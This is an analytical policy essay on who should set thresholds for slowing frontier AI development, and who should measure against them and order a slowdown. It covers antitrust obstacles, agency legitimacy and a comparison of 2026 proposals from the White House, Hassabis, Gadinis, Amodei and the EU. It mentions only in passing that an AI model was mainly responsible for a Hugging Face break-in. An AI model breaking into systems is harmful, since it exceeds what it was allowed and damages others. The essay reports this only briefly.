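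Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its terms. Suppose the largest training runs of three companies have used 10, 6 and 2 units of computing power. The order in the running example forbids any company to start a run larger than its last, so it would freeze all three at those levels. A common ceiling of 10 would stop the leader from going higher but let the other two catch up. The first rule limits total risk more tightly because it holds everyone back, but a self-interested leader would also choose it. A leader that supports the common ceiling is harder to accuse of using the slowdown to protect its lead. The operator should therefore publish who gains from each order.

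### Why the companies can't simply agree among themselves

If the companies could lawfully agree to slow down together, they might not need a public operator. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate or to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

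Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked documents, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The subscribers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They also cite the open letter of July 2026 as an early stage of the coordination, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules.

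The companies did not get their waiver that September. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. No exemption had become law when the subscribers sued. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

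Antitrust specialists mostly agree that companies should not get an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, surveyed experts from across the political spectrum, and almost none wanted Congress to create one. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineering society that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangers the public, and the Court refused to consider whether it was right. An agreement to train smaller models because large ones are dangerous would be legally vulnerable for a similar reason.

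Many of the experts wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, which can review a plan in advance and say whether they intend to challenge it. In 2026 the agencies had no general guidance in place. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and were asking for comments on a replacement, according to a Mercatus Center submission. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves room for some joint safety work. Sharing accident reports or testing methods seems much safer legally than agreeing on how fast to improve AI.

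Refusing a broad antitrust exemption was reasonable, because the exemption would have let the companies choose the goal, set the threshold and operate the brake themselves. But if a government refuses both an exemption and a slowdown law, each company has to slow down alone. A public operator would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a lawful order has not made an agreement with its rivals.

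### When is unelected power legitimate?

An operator that can resist companies and presidents may also be able to ignore voters. Woodward defended the role of political appointees in antitrust cases by saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Justice Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. The majority in *Slaughter* had a similar concern. Voters can remove a president, and through the president they can in principle influence everyone who enforces the law.

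Direct political control also has a democratic weakness, because it can leave a great deal to one person's discretion. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Voters judge everything a president does in one vote every four years, so they can hardly punish or reward a single decision about a model.

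In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to define when elected politicians may legitimately hand power to an independent agency. He argued that expertise alone is not enough, since experts can advise and let politicians decide. The main justification is that politicians can't otherwise keep a promise the public wants them to keep. Several other conditions must hold, and the trigger for an AI slowdown meets only some of them.

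| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | An order to slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can state a clear goal | Yes, such as 2 percent inflation | Yes, if they agree on a tolerated risk |
| Public preferences are fairly settled | Few people want high inflation | People disagree about the danger and about China |
| Politicians struggle to keep the promise | Often | Probably, where rivals or investors rely on it |
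| The instrument should work, and outside experts can judge it | Long record, many independent economists | Almost no record, and most experts work for the companies |
| The agency makes no big choices about values or about who gains | Mostly | Mostly for two weeks, but not for a year |
| Legislators can oversee the agency | Yes, with public data | Only with technical staff and access to secrets |
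| Officials can earn public esteem by keeping to the goal | Yes, as Volcker did | Uncertain, since nobody sees a prevented accident |

The second and fifth conditions are the hardest to meet. They allow an operator to apply a threshold the legislature has voted for and to order slowdowns of weeks or a few months, but not to choose how much risk to accept or to stop the industry indefinitely. A longer slowdown would shift so much wealth and military advantage that officials should not decide on it alone, so the earlier suggestion to require a legislative vote for renewal after a year fits Tucker's tests well. In a country whose legislature has not agreed how much risk to tolerate, the trigger fails the first two tests, and an independent operator would lack legitimacy even if its judgement were excellent.

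Tucker also wants the law to specify in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limit of its powers in an emergency. An AI operator that found a danger its threshold did not cover could, for example, order a 72-hour halt while the legislature met.

### Making the operator answer for its decisions

The operator should report on each decision when it makes it, including decisions not to act. A useful report would give every member's vote, the estimated chance of harm with and without a slowdown, and the evidence that would change members' minds. The operator should also predict things people can observe, such as the next model's score or the number of security incidents in the next quarter. If its predictions keep failing, it should lose some authority. Kohn thinks a candid account of mistakes can strengthen a central bank's credibility.

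Legislators can question the operator in regular hearings, as Congress does with the chairman of the Federal Reserve twice a year. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, so a small committee with clearance should hear it in private. The committee would also need its own technical staff, which the US Congress largely gave up when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Legislators can also use hearings to pressure the operator to do favours for local companies. Publishing all their other contacts with the operator would make it riskier for them to demand such favours.

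Courts should check whether the operator followed the law and had evidence for its decision, without making their own estimate of the danger. If a court suspended a 14-day order while it considered the case, it would in practice cancel the order. The law could keep short orders in force during a challenge, require a ruling on a 90-day order within 30 days, and compensate a company if the operator acted unlawfully. American legislators would also have to define terms such as "training run" carefully, because since 2024 judges have decided for themselves what an unclear law means instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

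An expiry date for the operator's powers would force the legislature to reconsider them and would reassure people who fear a permanent bureaucracy. It would also let opponents end those powers without passing a repeal. Both of the early banks that the Supreme Court cited in *Cook* ended this way when their 20-year charters expired. Congress declined to renew the First Bank's charter in 1811, by a single vote in each chamber, and President Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's in 1832. Both banks were independent of the president's daily control, but that did not save them.

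The operator of an AI brake could face a vote to renew its powers just as a model approached the threshold. The legislature could instead schedule a compulsory vote every five years and let the powers continue unless a majority voted to end them. If opponents insisted on an expiry date, the law could at least extend it automatically by a year whenever a slowdown was in force or a model had come within ten tasks of the threshold.

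## Testing the 2026 proposals function by function

At the end of 2026 the United States had a signed accord on AI safety and several rival plans for a regulator, but no federal law with a threshold for slowing down. The European Union had a law with a numerical threshold, but a company that crossed it did not have to slow down. Seven questions apply to each arrangement: who sets the goal, defines the threshold, measures, orders the slowdown, ends it, may override the order, and pays?

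### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Accord calls for four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026). Company staff monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. A second internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

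All four layers concern whether a company's controls work. None sets a level of capability at which the company has to stop, so an auditor could truthfully report excellent monitoring while one model after another passed 80 tasks. A board committee could order a halt, but its members answer to shareholders, who would lose money if training stopped. The auditor may also be in a weak position. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the company is to "partner with" an auditor, which suggests that the company chooses it.

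The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but they disagree on how much remains to be done. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

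Still, the Accord covers models in training, which some of the more ambitious plans do not.

### Two designs borrowed from finance

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

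The AI body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to run them. At first, companies would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body working by the end of the year. Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

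The leading AI companies would fund the body, which according to Fortune (2026) would also develop the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier". A company could therefore escape the tests by persuading the body to set those benchmarks slightly higher. FINRA limits such influence by requiring its public governors to outnumber its industry governors. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, mention a lasting worry that the public governors acquire conflicts of interest too.

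FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend any one of them without risking much of its budget. If five AI companies shared the costs equally, one company's withdrawal would cut the budget by a fifth.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the way accountants set their standards. Gadinis argues that the companies already have internal safety procedures but lack an independent written standard and auditors to check whether they follow it. A club run by the accounting profession began writing international standards in 1973. In 2001 reformers separated the standard-setting board from the industry. Its members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions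 now require those standards.

This is a better answer than Hassabis's to the question of who pays, at least for the people who write the standard. Accounting is a less encouraging model for a threshold that needs frequent revision. The international standard for insurance contracts took from 1997 to 2017 to complete. The board can also act very fast under pressure, which may be worse. In October 2008, when European governments were demanding relief for their banks, it skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses. An AI standards board might similarly loosen a threshold within days if a government insisted.

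Gadinis chose a private board because American agencies answer to the president. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet department exists, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants its version of FINRA to report to a Treasury official. Gadinis points out that the president could dismiss the official in charge in each case. Representative Ro Khanna's proposed independent agency has the same problem after *Trump v. Slaughter*. But an auditor's bad report matters because regulators and stock exchanges act on it, and no equivalent body would act on a bad report about a model in training.

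### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei proposed the broadest powers of anyone considered here. Stanton (2026) lists his principles for legislation in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
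3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A waiting period stops companies from immediately using a much more capable model to build the next one.
5. The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei had earlier considered two methods for the fifth principle. One was to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, and the other was to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching progress in safety and security. Parekh, who writes about the technology industry, reports that Amodei now prefers the second method, with a qualified agency in charge, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls this close to a "license to train". The method also resembles the policy that Westover opposed, since someone would have to judge whether a company's safety work was good enough.

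Anthropic's lobbying was more modest a month earlier. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill by the company. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds specify how large the harm must be, but a goal must also specify how likely it may be. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion in damage is hardly worth blocking. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* noted that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. That department is part of the president's administration, so the goal-setter's opponents would need to persuade only the president to keep the brake off.

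Amodei's November outline partly guards against this by leaving states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. If the federal government declined to act, California could still set a lower threshold. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

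Any federal version needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects Trump to veto whatever they pass.

#### The speed limit, in law and at Anthropic

The fourth principle, the most precise, would set a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which the agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time it may use the model for safety and security work, but not for research meant to make later models more capable.

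In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait so short that it is almost meaningless. If we are only six model generations away from an AI that nobody can stop, six such waits would add 84 days. Six of the waits proposed for the law would add about 12 to 18 months.

How much a wait matters depends on how long it takes to produce a new model. Suppose a company needs 120 days for each model and makes no progress during the wait.

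| Time to build a generation | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% | 50% |
| 14 days | 100% | 429% |

A fixed wait therefore matters little at an ordinary pace but a lot if AI starts taking only weeks to build its successors, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent. This makes the 14-day wait easier to defend than Häggström allows. But the figures are upper limits, because the company can continue research with its older models during the wait.

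Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Amodei would probably answer that this condition follows from being in a race. Anthropic did accept one larger delay, postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

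Anthropic performs every function in its own version. It decides which models advance the frontier and when training counts as finished, which starts the 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the January delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress on safety and security. Parekh adds that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. An embedded evaluator could at least check the 14-day rule, because it specifies a number.

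On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise those limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that OpenAI gave the government no role and named no enforcer, so the plan includes a threshold of sorts without assigning anyone to operate the brake.

### Europe's compute threshold

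The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

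A developer whose model crosses the threshold must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but does not have to pause. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025, so the threshold no longer identifies only the most advanced models.

The Commission can change the figure as training methods and hardware improve. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Officials propose and elected politicians can refuse, which is close to the division suggested earlier for revising a threshold. However, the Act never states how much risk is tolerable, so nobody can tell whether a new figure corrects the measurement or changes the goal.

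The Commission can also test a model itself through its AI Office. It can then ask the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers date only from August 2026, and the Act sets no criteria for lifting a restriction.

### The answers side by side

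In the table, "nobody named" marks a job that the text assigns to no one, and "unclear" marks one for which the outline can be read in more than one way.

| Question | White House Accord | Hassabis | Gadinis | Amodei | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Each company | The body, through its pass mark | The board, through its standards | Congress, or the agency if the law is vague | Parliament and Council, in words only |
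| Who defines the threshold? | Nobody named | The body | The board | A qualified agency | The Act, and the Commission can change it |
| Who measures? | The company and its outside auditor | The body, with federal laboratories | Outside auditors | Agencies or testers they license | The company, and the AI Office if it chooses |
| Who orders the stop? | Nobody named | The body, by refusing a pass | Not part of the accounting model | The government | The Commission |
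| Who ends it? | Nobody named | The body, by granting a pass | Not part of the accounting model | The wait expires; otherwise unclear | The Commission |
| Who may override? | Nobody named | The SEC, if it works like FINRA | Unclear | Unclear, apart from the courts | EU courts |
| Who pays? | Nobody named, presumably the company | The leading AI companies | A foundation pays the board, and companies usually pay auditors | Unclear | The EU for the AI Office, companies for their own tests |
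| Does it reach unreleased models? | Yes, but only to monitor them | Only in the last 30 days | If the standards do | Yes | Hardly |

The first row is the weakest. Legislators would recognise "systemic risk" or "unacceptable risk" as a goal, but neither phrase helps a tester choose between 80 tasks and 90. Whoever writes the test will make that choice, and under Hassabis's plan the companies would pay that person's salary.

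The last row matters just as much. Hassabis's body and Thune's office deal with releases. The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and a company may use a model only internally without triggering most of the Act's duties. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no customers, and a company that wanted to automate its own research would not need to release the models it used. If selling a powerful model requires approval and using it internally does not, the limit on releases could even encourage a company to keep its best models for itself. It may then move further ahead of what the public and its regulators can see.

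Release controls still help against misuse. A stranger can't use an unreleased model to design a weapon unless someone steals the model. Most of the risk from misuse therefore begins at release, but the risk of losing control begins earlier, in training.

### One test result under two designs

Suppose both Hassabis's plan and Amodei's have become law, with 80 of 100 tasks as the threshold. A company tests its new model and finds that it completes 83. The company intends to start using the model internally at once and to sell it in 120 days. The dates below are assumptions, apart from the 30 days in Hassabis's plan and the 60 days in Amodei's.

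#### The standards body

**On day 0**, the company's managers see the score. The standards body has no model to examine, because the company submits it at most 30 days before release.

From day 1 to day 89, the company's engineers use the model to help build its successor. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 over that period.

**Day 90.** The company submits the model, and testing begins.

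**Day 110.** The testers also find 83 completed tasks. The company replies that six of them had leaked.

On day 120, the body refuses to pass the model, so the company can't sell it in the United States. The company appeals to the SEC and keeps using the model internally, as it has for four months.

The process stalls at the start because, for the first 90 days, only the company's own managers can stop anything, and they are the people the threshold was supposed to restrain. The company can also prolong this period by postponing the release. After day 90 the body can protect customers, but by then the successor may be nearly finished, and the body won't see it either until a month before its release.

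#### The agency and the waiting period

On day 0, embedded evaluators see the score when the managers do. The waiting period begins, so the company may not use the model to improve later ones until day 60.

On day 3, the company objects that no wait applies because the model is not "significantly" more capable than its last one, which completed 76 tasks. The agency has to rule on this first.

**Day 14.** The agency rejects the objection. Licensed testers repeat the test on fresh tasks, and the model completes 81.

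On day 30, the agency announces that it intends to block internal use. The law requires a fair procedure, so the company gets time to respond.

On day 50, the company submits 400 pages and asks a judge to suspend any order. A senator from its home state calls the agency. The president, who can dismiss the agency's head, says publicly that the country must not fall behind.

**On day 60**, the wait expires. If the agency has neither extended it nor issued its order, the company may use the model to work on its successor.

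This design does much better at the start, because someone outside the company knows the score on the first day and one dangerous use of the model is already off limits. It stalls between day 30 and day 60, when the agency's head, the president or a judge could each prevent an order. Delay favours the company because the restriction expires automatically. Amodei is right to want a proper procedure, given how secretly officials acted against his own company's models in June. A law could keep the procedure but remove the company's incentive to delay by extending the restriction until the agency decides, up to a fixed limit.

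Under the Accord, the score of 83 would reach the board committee within days, and outsiders would learn of it only if the committee or the auditor published it. Under the AI Act, the company would have notified the Commission when the training run passed 10²⁵ operations, perhaps months before the test, but the score would have no automatic legal effect.

### The case for a single body

Readers may think the second timeline involved too many people. In July 2026, Amodei wanted an AI version of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a release immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The FAA writes safety rules, certifies aircraft designs and can ground a fleet. A single AI agency with similar powers could define the threshold, run the tests, and order and end the slowdown.

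An agency that both ran the tests and ordered the slowdown would be fast, because its testers could report directly to the people who decide. Dividing the work among several bodies adds places where it can fail. If three bodies must each act before a slowdown starts, and each independently acts promptly nine times in ten, all three do so only about 73 percent of the time. The nuclear safeguards system, whose work is also divided, took years to act against Iran.

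A single agency would also make the best use of the few people who can test a frontier model well. Thirty of them in one agency may achieve more than the same thirty split among three, and the people who run a test know best how far to trust its result.

Finally, voters and legislators could punish a failure more easily if one agency had every power it needed, because they would know whom to blame. When several bodies share a decision, the evaluators can say they warned the operator, the operator can say the warning was vague, and the legislature can say it relied on both.

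These are good arguments, and aviation supports some of them. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, a single order took effect across the country the same day. But the order came after China and the European Union had acted, and after a second crash had brought the death toll to 346. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated in December 2018 that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A congressional committee made the estimate public a year later.

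The FAA had the expertise, the authority and the estimate. But it had also certified the aircraft, partly by relying on Boeing's own employees, so a grounding would have cast doubt on its earlier work. An outside measurer with the right to publish would have shown the estimate to airlines and passengers in December. An AI agency that had approved a model would face the same embarrassment if its testers later found a danger.

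Congress has separated such functions before for this reason. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until a 1974 law split it in two. That same year, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation. The board's investigators sometimes have to conclude that the FAA, the regulator within that department, was at fault.

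Speed is a weaker reason for having a single agency than it seems, because an automatic two-week slowdown would begin when the certificate was issued, however many bodies existed. The delays in the Amodei timeline came mostly from the hearing, the court and the president, and a single agency would face all of them. A single agency would also be easier to capture. A president who wanted no slowdown could gain control of the threshold, the tests and the order by dismissing one person, and might never have to reject an awkward finding in public.

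Blame can be clear even when several bodies share the work, if each publishes its own decisions with dates. For example, if an evaluator certifies 83 tasks on 3 March and the operator cancels the slowdown on 10 March, the evaluator has done its job and the operator has to explain the cancellation.

The shortage of experts is harder to address. Shared testing tools and staff on loan would help, but a small country with a dozen qualified testers may have to put them all in one agency. Its legislature could still set the tolerated level of risk itself and ask a foreign institute to repeat the most important tests.
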